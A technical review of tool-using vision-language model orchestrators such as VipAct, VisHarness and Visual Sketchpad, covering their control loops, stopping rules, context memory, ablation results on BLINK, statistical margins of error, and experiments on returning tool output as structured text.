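Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether a VLM trusts a tool over its own reading of an image. They used photographs containing a known object and inserted text resembling a detector's report. With a correct report that the object was present, the model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. With a false report that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 0.142. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the probability only to 0.461. Each trial had just one false report and no second tool to check it against, so an orchestrator with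 several sources might do better.

Real tool errors seem to do less damage. Among 309 calls where the tool was wrong and the model's earlier answer was right, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 (13.9%). The estimate is rough because another VLM judged which tool results were wrong, and its two rounds of judgements disagreed on 35% of the calls.

A model can also put too little weight on good evidence. In Wang and Wang's system, the model checks whether a line is straight by drawing a straight one beside it. It usually puts the new line in the right place, and the picture may clearly show the original curving away, but the model often still reports that the original is straight. Wang and Wang suggest that it has learned from many genuine illusions, in which lines that look bent are straight. They saw this behaviour when reading transcripts and don't give a rate for it.

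Checking each result can help when the orchestrator can detect the fault. VisHarness's prompt includes a warning that tools may be wrong and an instruction to inspect every result. In one example, VisHarness had to outline a cup containing tea leaves. It gave the segmenter the phrase "teacup", detected that the segmenter had also outlined an empty cup, and tried "white teacup with handle". The overlap with the correct region rose from 43.65% to 94.82%. Fan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate recovery, so it doesn't show how often recovery succeeds. They also note that VisHarness can't correct an error it fails to detect.

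An orchestrator can also stop using a tool that isn't working. *AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes training examples in which a tool is broken and the model detects the failure, then answers from its own view of the image.

### The general form of the loop

Most of these systems share the same basic structure, which takes two formulas to describe. At step *t*, the orchestrator has a context Cₜ, containing the question, the images and everything that has happened so far. It chooses an action aₜ:

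aₜ ~ π(· | Cₜ)

Here π is the policy, which is the VLM treated as a set of probabilities for everything it might write next. The symbol ~ means that the action is drawn from those probabilities. VipAct sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable text instead of varying its output.

The action is either a tool call, including its inputs, or a final answer. After a tool call, the context grows with the observation oₜ, as it does in Visual Sketchpad:

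Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The symbol ⊕ means "append", and rₜ is the reasoning that the orchestrator wrote before acting. *DeepVoyager-VL* (2026), which describes an agent that searches the web for text and images, uses this formula. *ToolAnchor* (2026) treats the final answer as the last action, with no observation after it.

In these terms, VisProg and ViperGPT draw all their actions at once, from π(a₁, …, aₙ | q), with only the question as context. In VipAct's loop, all observations, including wrong ones, can influence later steps. For example, the misleading reading of 97 stays in the context after the orchestrator finds the better one.

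In the first formula, whether to call a tool, which one to call, what inputs to give it and when to stop are all part of the choice of what to write next. A designer who wants to control one of these decisions separately has to add something outside the policy, as Liu and colleagues did with their classifier.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule lets the orchestrator end the loop at any step. VipAct's "Final Answer:" label and Visual Sketchpad's "Terminate" action both work this way, so a confident model may answer before using any tool.

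Other systems require the agent to make certain calls before it decides. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether something named in a prompt is really in the image. The agent must run a segmenter at least once before accepting or rejecting the prompt. Before accepting, it must also zoom in on the region it intends to select.

VisHarness requires the orchestrator to call a last tool, MergeBoxMask, which combines results from different parts of the image, removes duplicates and produces the result for scoring. The orchestrator then checks that result and marks its answer with a tag. If it doesn't call MergeBoxMask, its prediction is empty, even if it found every object.

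Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B often made this mistake. On a test of finding small objects in crowded scenes, MergeBoxMask made up 8.7% of its calls, compared with 33.7% for VisHarness, a version of the same model trained to use the tools. A very low score from an untrained orchestrator may therefore be due more to a missed submission than to poor vision.

A separate component can also judge whether the work is complete. In *OctoTools* (2025), a general-purpose system, a "context verifier" checks after every step whether the available information is enough to solve the problem. The agents in *Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) write code to produce an image and check the output with external visual tools. They have no fixed budget and stop once they judge the output complete. Such checks work best when there is something definite to test. For the two circles, a tool can measure depth, but it can't verify that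 the orchestrator has identified the right object.

Any of these rules can fail to stop a run, so most systems also set a limit. They differ in what happens when a run reaches it:

- *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes an agent for working with charts that allows five rounds of tool calls per task. If the model asks for more, the task ends with partial results.
- *VISOR* (2026) describes an agent that searches document pages. At the final turn, it receives all the evidence collected so far and an instruction to answer.
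- Wang and Wang allow ten rounds. If the main agent uses up its token budget, a simpler "rescue agent" with a lower limit takes over, so every question receives a valid answer.

Forced and rescued answers avoid an automatic failure, but some will be guesses, and a random guess on a two-option question is right half the time. Two systems with the same accuracy could therefore differ considerably in how often they finish their reasoning, so it helps to report the completion rate as well.

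### How many turns are enough

Fan and colleagues report both figures in an experiment with VisHarness. They varied the limit from 2 to 12 turns, with at most one tool call per turn, and tested two tasks. The segmentation task was to outline every object that matched a phrase, and there could be none, one or several. The counting task was to count the objects that matched a more detailed description, often in crowded scenes.

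With low turn limits, VisHarness completed fewer runs and performed poorly on both tasks. Accuracy and completion levelled off after about six turns for segmentation and about eight for counting.

The number of calls a task needs explains part of this pattern. A common route for segmentation takes three calls, one to locate the objects, one to outline them and one to submit the result with MergeBoxMask, so a limit of two rules it out. In a crowded counting scene, VisHarness may first split the image into pieces and then sharpen some of them, which brings the total to five. The plateaus at six and eight therefore leave around three turns for correcting mistakes.

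Accuracy and completion rose together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting mistakes and how much from finishing. The useful number of turns will also vary with the tools, because an orchestrator that can get boxes and outlines from one call needs fewer turns than one that must make two calls.

*SAM 3* (2025) introduces a segmentation model and an agent that uses it to find objects from complicated descriptions. The agent stops when it returns the regions it has selected or reports that there is nothing to select. Especially hard requests can take as many as 60 steps. Each step adds an image, so long searches strain the VLM's context limit and its ability to reason about many images at once.

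### What to keep in the context

Appending every picture to the context soon uses many tokens. Suppose each picture takes 1,000 tokens and an orchestrator receives a new one in each of ten rounds. Its context then holds 11,000 tokens of images, including the original photograph. Keeping only the original and the latest picture would take 2,000.

VisHarness keeps only the pictures from the latest tool call. Before it adds a new result, it replaces older ones with short text placeholders that give each image's name. Fan and colleagues write this as

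Mₜ₊₁ = U(A(Mₜ), aₜ, oₜ)

where M is the memory, A replaces the old pictures and U adds the latest action and observation. The text of earlier steps remains. The system also stores the old images outside the context, so the orchestrator can still send one to a tool by name.

Fan and colleagues used part of each task's validation data to compare this method with keeping every picture. In the table, mask overlap is the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions, as a percentage. Counting error is the average difference between the predicted and true counts. Peak memory is the most graphics-card memory the model needed to store its context.

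| Measure | Segmentation, all pictures | Segmentation, placeholders | Counting, all pictures | Counting, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens per trajectory | 4,608 | 1,081 | 15,253 | 4,136 |
| Peak memory (GiB) | 7.66 | 5.05 | 22.03 | 10.16 |
| Mask overlap (higher is better) | 56.24 | 55.82 | n/a | n/a |
| Counting error (lower is better) | n/a | n/a | 7.97 | 7.84 |

Placeholders reduced visual tokens by 76.5% for segmentation and 72.9% for counting, with almost no effect on accuracy. These tasks suit the method because a new set of boxes usually replaces the previous set, so there is little reason to look at earlier pictures. VisHarness was also trained with placeholders, which may put the version that keeps every picture at a disadvantage. The result could differ for questions that require comparing several earlier views.

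In Wang and Wang's illusion system, by contrast, each operation edits a copy of its source image and saves the result under a new name, such as "img_001", leaving the original unchanged. Every version stays in the context until the system answers.

This registry lets the orchestrator draw a line on one version of an image, crop another and compare the two later. It can also return to a clean copy if it draws a line in the wrong place. Wang and Wang didn't test the system without the registry, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The images take up more of the token budget with each round, which makes the rescue agent more likely to have to take over.

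*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates what the orchestrator receives from what the system stores. After a depth estimate, for example, the orchestrator receives a coloured map, while the system saves the full grid of numbers under a name. After each round of tool calls, an update lists the saved images, data and web addresses. The orchestrator can then request a calculation in ordinary language, such as the average depth within each detected cabinet. A fresh copy of the same VLM writes code that uses the saved masks and depth values directly.

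For the two circles, this would avoid a small weakness in VipAct, which by default saves its depth map as a JPEG. That format allows only 256 levels of grey, and its compression can alter them slightly. The difference between 97 and 141 is large enough to remain clear, but the order of two points at nearly the same depth could be reversed. Saved numbers wouldn't solve the railing problem, though, because the orchestrator would still have to decide which point to measure.

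OpenVLHarness raised GPT-6 Astra's average score across 22 benchmarks from 60.3 to 70.2. GPT-6 Astra is a much newer model than GPT-4o, which VipAct used. Six of the benchmarks involve searching for information, often on the web, so vision expert models account for only part of the gain. The comparison also covers the whole system, including its tools, code-writing and memory.

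## Comparing whole systems and removing their parts

VipAct's ten-point gain over GPT-4o on BLINK, like OpenVLHarness's gain over GPT-6 Astra, was measured for the whole system, so it can't by itself show which part caused the improvement. But Zhang and colleagues also tested VipAct with parts removed and reported the score for every sub-task. Their main results use the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they show what an orchestrator could add to a leading model of that time. Newer models have different baselines.

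### VipAct against GPT-4o alone

The table compares GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o prompted to think step by step, and GPT-4o inside VipAct. The question counts are for the validation half of BLINK, and VipAct's scores are consistent with those counts.

| Sub-task | Questions | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o, step by step (%) | VipAct (%) | VipAct's gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 124 | 64.52 | 73.39 | 90.80 | 26.28 |
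| Counting | 120 | 50.83 | 65.00 | 70.00 | 19.17 |
| Visual similarity | 135 | 65.44 | 63.70 | 81.48 | 16.04 |
| Jigsaw | 150 | 60.00 | 62.00 | 68.00 | 8.00 |
| Object localisation | 122 | 56.00 | 60.66 | 63.11 | 7.11 |
| Spatial relation | 143 | 79.92 | 82.52 | 86.70 | 6.78 |
| Visual correspondence | 172 | 86.05 | 82.56 | 91.28 | 5.23 |
| Functional correspondence | 130 | 57.69 | 57.69 | 61.50 | 3.81 |
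| Semantic correspondence | 139 | 56.83 | 57.55 | 60.40 | 3.57 |
| Multi-view reasoning | 133 | 60.15 | 53.38 | 62.63 | 2.48 |
| Average | | 63.74 | 65.85 | 73.59 | 9.85 |

Zhang and colleagues print an average of 73.79 for VipAct, but its ten scores average 73.59.

Depth, counting and similarity account for 62% of VipAct's total gain. The other seven sub-tasks improve by 5.3 points on average. This pattern roughly matches the tools VipAct can call, which include a depth estimator, an object detector and a similarity tool. It has no tool that matches points between two images or measures how a camera moved, and its gains on semantic correspondence and multi-view reasoning are among the smallest.

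Asking GPT-4o to think step by step accounts for 14 of the 19 points gained on counting, so the tools contribute less than the full gain suggests. GPT-4o's starting score was also low for the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the small open model that could not follow VipAct's format, answered 63.33% of the counting questions correctly with no special prompt.

Two of GPT-4o's scores may come from the test half of BLINK rather than the validation half. Its 65.44% on similarity matches 89 correct answers out of 136, and its 56.00% on localisation matches 70 out of 125, which are the numbers of questions in the test half. The step-by-step scores fit the validation half, so they are a safer comparison for these two sub-tasks. Compared with them, VipAct's gain on similarity is still large, at 17.8 points, but its gain on localisation shrinks to 2.5 points.

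On MMVP, a set of image pairs that CLIP confuses, VipAct scored 70.7% and GPT-4o alone scored 68.0%. If the scores are for pairs, that is a difference of four pairs out of 150. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's score to 61.0%. Most of VipAct's vision experts are little help on MMVP, where the questions are about things like which way an animal faces.

Zhang and colleagues tried several other ways of prompting GPT-4o on BLINK. Tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, averaged 64.94%. Set-of-Mark, which overlays labelled regions on the image, averaged 60.13%, below GPT-4o with no help. The researchers found that the labels cluttered the image and could be confused with the circles and letters already drawn on it.

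Zhang and colleagues describe VipAct as the best method on every sub-task, but the appendix to their 2024 preprint contains some exceptions. In those tests, they gave GPT-4o one to five worked examples before each question and chose the examples in three ways. The best of these 15 settings tied with VipAct on jigsaw (68.00%) and visual correspondence (91.28%) and beat it on localisation (63.93%). However, nobody could have known in advance which setting to use, and the examples led to much lower scores on counting (between 20% and 32%) and spatial relation (below 50%).

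Other orchestrators built on GPT-4o also did better than VipAct on some sub-tasks. Janjua and colleagues list Visual Sketchpad at 70.7% on jigsaw and 65.4% on localisation, both slightly above VipAct, but at 80.8% on visual correspondence, well below it. They list MMFactory, which assembles programs from a store of tools and models, at 75.3% on jigsaw. Zhang and colleagues didn't include either system in their comparison.

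### Why program-writing systems score near zero on depth

Zhang and colleagues ran MM-ReAct, ViperGPT and VisProg with GPT-4o in place of their original language models. None of the three systems accepts several images at once, so they have scores on only four sub-tasks.

| Sub-task | Guessing (%) | MM-ReAct (%) | ViperGPT (%) | VisProg (%) | VipAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 50 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.80 |
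| Counting | 25 | 30.00 | 29.17 | 3.33 | 70.00 |
| Spatial relation | 50 | 63.64 | 48.95 | 31.47 | 86.70 |
| Object localisation | 50 | 0.00 | 18.85 | 14.75 | 63.11 |

MM-ReAct got one of the 124 depth questions right, and the other two systems got none. Picking a circle at random would get about 62 right, so the systems were not giving valid answers. To compare the depth of two points, a program first needs their coordinates, but these systems have no tool that can find a red circle drawn on a photograph. The program therefore fails when it runs, and it has no fallback. Choosing A or B at random after a failure would have raised all three scores to about 50% without any better understanding of depth.

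VipAct has a marker detector, which the older systems lack. The orchestrator's prompt describes this tool with references to red circles and two regions labelled "A" and "B", which is the format of BLINK's depth questions. The 90-point gap on depth therefore shows the value of having that detector, plus some way to recover from an error. It is poor evidence about whether writing a program in advance is worse than deciding step by step. A better test would give ViperGPT the same detector.

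The older systems also write their programs without seeing the image, but that can't explain the zeros. VipAct's orchestrator still scored 69.35% on depth when Zhang and colleagues hid the image from it and left its tools in place.

MM-ReAct's best result was on spatial relation, probably because those questions name the objects, so an ordinary detector can find them. The older systems could have attempted the six sub-tasks with no score by using a common workaround, pasting the images side by side into one picture. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o alone, its average on those sub-tasks fell by only 3.9 points, to 60.4%.

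### How much could be chance

Each sub-task has between 120 and 172 questions, and a different set of questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. If a system answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For VipAct on depth, *p* is 0.908 and *n* is 124, so the margin of error is 5.1 points either way. For GPT-4o alone, it is 8.4 points. The margin for the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is 9.8 points here. The gain of 26.3 points is far larger than that. On multi-view reasoning, the gain is 2.5 points and the margin is 11.7, so that result is no real evidence of improvement.

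This is too pessimistic in one respect, because both systems answered the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, has no effect on the difference between them. Suppose VipAct is right and GPT-4o wrong on *b* questions, and the reverse happens on *c* questions. Then

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with a margin of about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

VipAct's gain on multi-view reasoning is about three questions out of 133, or about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues publish only the total scores, so *b* and *c* are unknown. If they were 13 and 10, the margin would be 7 points, still much larger than the gain.

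Averaging over the ten sub-tasks makes the error much smaller. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, VipAct's average gain of 9.8 points over GPT-4o has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain VipAct's overall gain on these sub-tasks, or its 7.7-point gain over step-by-step prompting.

Zhang and colleagues ran every experiment three times and averaged the results, but repetition doesn't make up for the small number of questions. They also report an average p-value of 0.006 for VipAct against the best other methods. A gain of three questions would not by itself produce a p-value that low, so the average doesn't show that the gain on each sub-task is reliable.

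### What happens when parts are missing

Zhang and colleagues tested four reduced versions of VipAct:

- "No experts" has no vision expert models, but keeps the specialised agents.
- "No agents" has no specialised agents, but keeps the vision experts.
- "Instructions only" also has no agents, but the orchestrator's own prompt includes the instructions that the agents would have received.
- "No image" gives the orchestrator only the names of the image files. It can still send the images to its tools and agents.

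| Sub-task | Full VipAct (%) | No experts (%) | No agents (%) | Instructions only (%) | No image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 90.80 | 72.58 | 85.62 | 75.00 | 69.35 |
| Counting | 70.00 | 57.44 | 62.45 | 67.50 | 59.71 |
| Visual similarity | 81.48 | 64.34 | 65.72 | 80.00 | 77.78 |
| Jigsaw | 68.00 | 65.67 | 62.32 | 66.00 | 61.33 |
| Object localisation | 63.11 | 57.44 | 58.49 | 63.93 | 60.66 |
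| Spatial relation | 86.70 | 81.37 | 81.96 | 82.52 | 83.22 |
| Visual correspondence | 91.28 | 83.63 | 75.48 | 85.47 | 78.49 |
| Functional correspondence | 61.50 | 59.42 | 55.25 | 58.46 | 53.85 |
| Semantic correspondence | 60.40 | 58.59 | 56.32 | 59.71 | 51.08 |
| Multi-view reasoning | 62.63 | 56.40 | 46.75 | 48.87 | 48.12 |
| Average | 73.59 | 65.69 | 65.04 | 68.75 | 64.36 |

Removing any one of VipAct's experts, its agents or the orchestrator's view of the image lowers its average to between 64% and 66%. GPT-4o reaches 65.85% with a one-line instruction to reason step by step, so each removal cancels VipAct's advantage over that prompt. The three averages are too close to rank the parts by importance, because the margin of error on the difference between any two is more than three points.

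The losses are also too large to add up in a simple way. Taking out the experts costs 7.9 points and taking out the agents costs 8.6, a total of 16.5, yet the full system is only 9.8 points better than GPT-4o alone. Some arithmetic shows what this implies. Let *x* be the average score of VipAct's loop with neither experts nor agents. If each group of tools added its own share regardless of the other, then

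73.6 = *x* + (65.0 − *x*) + (65.7 − *x*)

which makes *x* equal to 57.1. That is well below the 63.7 that GPT-4o scores when it simply answers the question. Either the loop without tools does considerably worse than no loop, or the experts and agents make each other more useful. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the loop with neither, which would have settled it. The sub-tasks suggest that there is some truth in both explanations.

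On similarity, the two groups do seem to depend on each other, since removing either one returns the score to GPT-4o's baseline of about 65%. However, "Instructions only" scores 80.00%, so a separate agent is hardly needed. The gain seems to come from combining the vision experts with instructions on how to compare images.

Multi-view reasoning fits the other explanation. VipAct with no agents scores 46.75%, which is 13 points worse than GPT-4o alone and slightly worse than guessing. Step-by-step prompting also hurts on this sub-task, and least-to-most prompting, which splits a question into simpler ones, lowers the score to 45.86%. Long reasoning in words apparently makes GPT-4o worse at judging which way a camera moved. The agents add 16 points, but this mostly recovers what the loop lost, and the full system ends up only 2.5 points ahead of GPT-4o alone. Visual correspondence shows the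 same pattern, with 75.48% for VipAct with no agents and 86.05% for GPT-4o alone. Judging by an ablation alone would badly overstate what the agents add to a single model on these two sub-tasks.

The depth sub-task provides the clearest evidence for vision experts because the gain is large and the reason for it is obvious. Without the experts, VipAct scores 72.58%, almost the same as GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting. With them, it scores 18 points higher.

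### Hiding the image from the orchestrator

Hiding the image lowers the average score by 9.2 points, even though the agents can still see and describe it. The MMVP score falls from 70.7% to 54.0%, much worse than GPT-4o alone. No other removal lowers the MMVP score below 66.0%.

Zhang and colleagues read the trajectories to find out why. Without the image, the orchestrator made general plans that no longer suited the question and gave the agents vaguer instructions about what to focus on. For a question about camera movement, for example, an orchestrator that sees both pictures can choose an object as a reference point and ask about it. The orchestrator without the image also had trouble when tools disagreed or returned an error message, because it had no view of its own to fall back on.

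The drop in accuracy on depth questions, from 90.80% to 69.35%, is surprising because the orchestrator can answer them with two coordinates and a depth map, which it can get without seeing the photograph. It may have chosen less suitable tools, or relied on an agent's description instead of the depth values. Counting the tool calls in each version would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy.

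Three sub-tasks lose less than four points each: localisation (2.5), spatial relation (3.5) and visual similarity (3.7). Questions on the first two name the objects involved, so the orchestrator can mostly infer what to request from the question alone.

### Two odd results

Localisation accuracy rises from 63.11% to 63.93% in the "instructions only" version. This is one more correct answer out of 122 questions, a difference too small to need an explanation.

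The depth result in the same version is harder to dismiss. The score falls to 75.00%, even though the depth estimator and marker detector are still there. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate agents produce more detailed reasoning, and they report that the full system generated over 80% more text than this version. But the "no agents" version also lacks separate agents, and it scores 85.62%. The two versions were meant to differ only in that the lower-scoring one has the agents' instructions in the orchestrator's prompt. Adding those instructions therefore appears to have lowered the score on this sub-task by 10.6 points.

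This may be because the instructions ask for very detailed descriptions of marks and the objects they point to, which could lead the orchestrator to describe the circles itself and never request the depth map. The difference could also be due to chance, since its margin of error is 9.8 points and a few odd results are expected among 50 scores. The trajectories would show whether the orchestrator called the depth estimator less often.

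### How fair the comparison is

VipAct uses far more computation per question than GPT-4o alone because it calls GPT-4o several times, sometimes through agents that write long descriptions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and report a total running time of under two hours for BLINK and MMVP, but they don't compare the number of tokens each method used. Some of VipAct's gain might therefore come simply from using more computation. A direct check would be to have GPT-4o answer each question several times, with the same total computation as VipAct, and take the most common answer, much as the DART study did with its single models.

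Some evidence suggests that extra computation is not the main factor. Tree-of-thought prompting also makes GPT-4o produce much more reasoning, but it gained just over one point. If the model has misread an image, more reasoning may only produce more elaborate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these longer chains often had little connection to the image. The ablation results on depth also suggest that computation is not the main factor, since an orchestrator with agents but no vision experts did no better than a simple prompt.

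The choice of questions also favours VipAct, which was tested on only ten of BLINK's 14 sub-tasks. Zhang and colleagues left out the IQ test because it measures reasoning more than perception. They also left out art style, forensic detection and relative reflectance, to which that reason doesn't apply, and none of VipAct's experts addresses these three directly. VipAct's average gain over the ten sub-tasks is therefore likely to be higher than its gain on all of BLINK would be, and its gain on ordinary questions about photographs could be smaller still. Later researchers have also tended to use the sub-tasks where tools have an obvious use. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), for example, takes its five sub-tasks from Visual Sketchpad.

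Finally, all the ablations use one base model. The AAAI version of the paper also mentions gains with other VLMs, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are from the same generation as GPT-4o and may well share its weaknesses.

### Whether newer models still gain

In a more recent comparison, Janjua and colleagues ran GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on its own and inside Visual Sketchpad, using Sketchpad's published code. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools. The table adds VipAct's scores on the same sub-tasks, except for depth. The depth scores come from HardBLINK, which uses three to five markers, so VipAct has no comparable score.

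| Sub-task | GPT-5 Mini alone (%) | GPT-5 Mini in Sketchpad (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone (%) | VipAct with GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardBLINK depth | 52.42 | 63.71 | 55.65 | n/a |
| Visual correspondence | 76.74 | 91.86 | 91.86 | 91.28 |
| Object localisation | 58.20 | 67.21 | 70.49 | 63.11 |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.24 | 60.43 | 64.03 | 60.40 |
| Multi-view reasoning | 41.35 | 47.37 | 48.12 | 62.63 |
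| Jigsaw | 76.00 | 79.33 | 78.00 | 68.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's depth score in the table is the average of its three HardBLINK scores. Janjua and colleagues report 57.79% in their summary of results.

Sketchpad improved GPT-5 Mini on all six sub-tasks, by an average of 8.7 points with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Only the gain on visual correspondence is clearly larger than its own margin of error. The average gain is close to the 8.6 points that Sketchpad added to GPT-4o in 2024 on a different mix of vision tasks.

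An orchestrator could also achieve a large gain like this one by obtaining the points' coordinates and comparing them, without matching anything in the pictures. The two views in most of these image pairs differ very little, so the matching point is usually near the same position in both. Janjua and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the images and picks the option with coordinates closest to those of the original point. It scored 85%, compared with 76.74% for GPT-5 Mini.

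The depth result is less impressive than it looks for a different reason. Sketchpad gets its depth maps from Depth Anything, the family of models that Bigverdi and colleagues used to place HardBLINK's markers, yet it scores only 63.71% overall, with 71.77% on three markers and 56.45% on five. The orchestrator evidently fails to use most of the information in the depth map, either because it doesn't request the map or because it reads it badly.

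GPT-5 Mini is also a poor stand-in for a stronger model. On the five sub-tasks that the two studies share, it averages 61.1% without tools, slightly below the 63.8% that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-4o. The prompts differ, so it is uncertain which model is better, but GPT-5 Mini has plenty of room to improve. The experiment shows that a newer small model can still benefit from tools, but not whether the best models do.

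Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that using a larger model can be an alternative to adding tools. Without tools, Gemini averages 68.0% on the six sub-tasks, about the same as GPT-5 Mini with Sketchpad (68.3%). Gemini also scores higher than VipAct on four of the five sub-tasks they have in common. The exception is multi-view reasoning, where Gemini scores 48.12%, no better than guessing.

Later models do better still on the benchmark as a whole. *Molmo2* (2026), which introduces a family of open VLMs, includes tool-free scores from January 2026 on BLINK's validation half. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.8%. *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, a page on the benchmark-results website Wizwand, has matching figures and adds 69.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 68.7% for GPT-5 Mini and 66.5% for GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and GPT-5 Mini, a small commercial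 one, thus scored slightly higher than the full GPT-5.

These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Wizwand's *General Multimodal Understanding on BLINK* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.1%, almost 15 points lower, and GPT-5 at 57.9%, with GPT-4o about level with both at 59.0%. Differences in prompts, choice of questions or allowed reasoning time could all contribute. Even without tools, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than ten points, so a ten-point gain from tools means little unless both scores come from the same study.

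Gemini 3 Pro's score is nonetheless high enough to leave less room for tools to improve it. It is above VipAct's average of 73.6%, though that average covers only ten sub-tasks, and about eight points below the human average of 95.7%. If an orchestrator removed 27% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, as VipAct did with GPT-4o's, the score would rise by only 3.4 points. The validation half has about 1,900 questions, which is enough to detect an overall gain of that size, but a single sub-task with 130 questions is too small to detect it.

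Researchers would also have to check which sub-tasks the model still gets wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro already judges depth well and fails mainly on sub-tasks with no suitable expert, VipAct's tools would correct few of its errors. OpenVLHarness's gain with GPT-6 Astra shows that an orchestrator can still help a much newer model on other benchmarks, but neither that result nor any of the comparisons here isolates what vision experts add to a model that strong.

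## Experiments on the form in which tool results are returned

GPT-5 Mini did poorly on depth in Visual Sketchpad, perhaps because it couldn't read the depth maps it received. One way to test this is to change only the form of the tool result. Janjua and colleagues tried this in April 2026 and found that a VLM often gains little from a tool's output as an image but a great deal from a short text version of it.

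### Building a Perception Program by hand

Janjua and colleagues call the text version a Perception Program. It is a structured list, not executable code, and an ordinary script writes it from the tool's output without any training or extra model calls. Each item has an identifier, a location, a reading from the tool and sometimes a label, such as an object's category. Coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 along each axis, whatever the size of the image. Some lists also state how the items relate to one another.

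For depth, the script divides the map into a square grid and records the minimum and maximum value in each cell. Take a picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high, with a 4-by-4 grid numbered row by row from the top left. Cell 6 is the second cell in the second row, and its centre is at pixel (300, 225). Its location in the list is therefore

(1000 × 300 / 800, 1000 × 225 / 600) = (375, 375)

Cell 7 is immediately to the right, at (625, 375). A real cell contains thousands of depth values, but suppose that each of these has only four. Larger values mean nearer points.

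| Cell | Depth values | Minimum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.35, 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

To decide which of two neighbouring cells is in front, the script compares their means. It requires a small margin *m*, so that tiny differences don't count:

cell *a* is in front of cell *b* if mean(*a*) > mean(*b*) + *m*

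If *m* is 0.05, cell 6 is in front, because 0.68 is greater than 0.50. The VLM then receives text along these lines:

```
- p: 6
  c: [375, 375]
  r: [0.62, 0.74]
- p: 7
  c: [625, 375]
  r: [0.31, 0.80]
relations:
- [6, in-front-of, 7]
```

The list omits the means, which can matter when a cell contains a thin object. The mean of 0.80 in cell 7 might combine a railing with a distant wall behind it. A marker on that railing would then be nearer than anything in cell 6, even though the list ranks cell 6 as nearer. Smaller cells make such cases rarer but produce a longer list.

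The other sub-tasks use different tools and readings:

- For multi-view reasoning, the script reduces an optical flow model's estimate of motion to the word "left" or "right" in each cell of a 10-by-10 grid.
- For visual correspondence, each item is a matched pair of points, with a location in each image.
- For object localisation, each item is one detection from the object detector.
- For semantic correspondence, each of the four answer options gets a similarity score.
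- For the jigsaw, the list scores how well two edges of each candidate piece fit the picture.

### No tool, raw output and structured text

Janjua and colleagues tested each VLM in three conditions. In the no-tool condition, it received only the images and the question. In the raw condition, it also received the tool's output as a picture. In the third condition, it received the Perception Program instead of that picture. Gemini's depth score without a tool is again the average of its three HardBLINK scores.

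| Sub-task | GPT-5 Mini, no tool (%) | GPT-5 Mini, raw (%) | GPT-5 Mini, text (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tool (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, raw (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardBLINK depth | 52.42 | 65.05 | 81.45 | 55.65 | 61.83 | 77.68 |
| Multi-view reasoning | 41.35 | 45.11 | 86.47 | 48.12 | 33.83 | 63.91 |
| Visual correspondence | 76.74 | 75.58 | 94.19 | 91.86 | 91.86 | 96.51 |
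| Jigsaw | 76.00 | 66.00 | 91.33 | 78.00 | 88.00 | 96.67 |
| Object localisation | 58.20 | 59.02 | 93.44 | 70.49 | 57.38 | 77.05 |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.24 | 53.24 | 64.03 | 64.03 | 66.19 | 74.10 |
| Average | 59.7 | 60.7 | 85.2 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 81.0 |

On average, the raw pictures raised GPT-5 Mini's score by one point and lowered Gemini's by 1.5 points. Both models scored higher with the text version than in either other condition on every sub-task. The raw picture clearly helped GPT-5 Mini only on depth, where the text version added another 16 points.

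Raw output lowered Gemini's score on multi-view reasoning from 48.12% to 33.83%, a loss of 19 correct answers out of 133 questions. Guessing would score 50%, so Gemini seems to have often misinterpreted the flow picture. It may have applied the familiar rule that when a camera slides sideways, everything in view shifts the opposite way. That would reverse its answers, because the cameras in these questions circle an object, and if the object stays in the middle of the picture, the background shifts the same way as the camera. Janjua and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

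In the flow picture, warm colours mean motion to the right and cool colours mean motion to the left. Janjua and colleagues gave three small open models a worked example that explained the colours, but gave none to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini. With this example, the raw picture raised InternVL3.5-4B's score from 45.86% to 75.18% and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 45.90% to 67.66%. Part of the problem with raw pictures is therefore that models lack an explanation of the colours, which a designer could supply without converting the picture to text.

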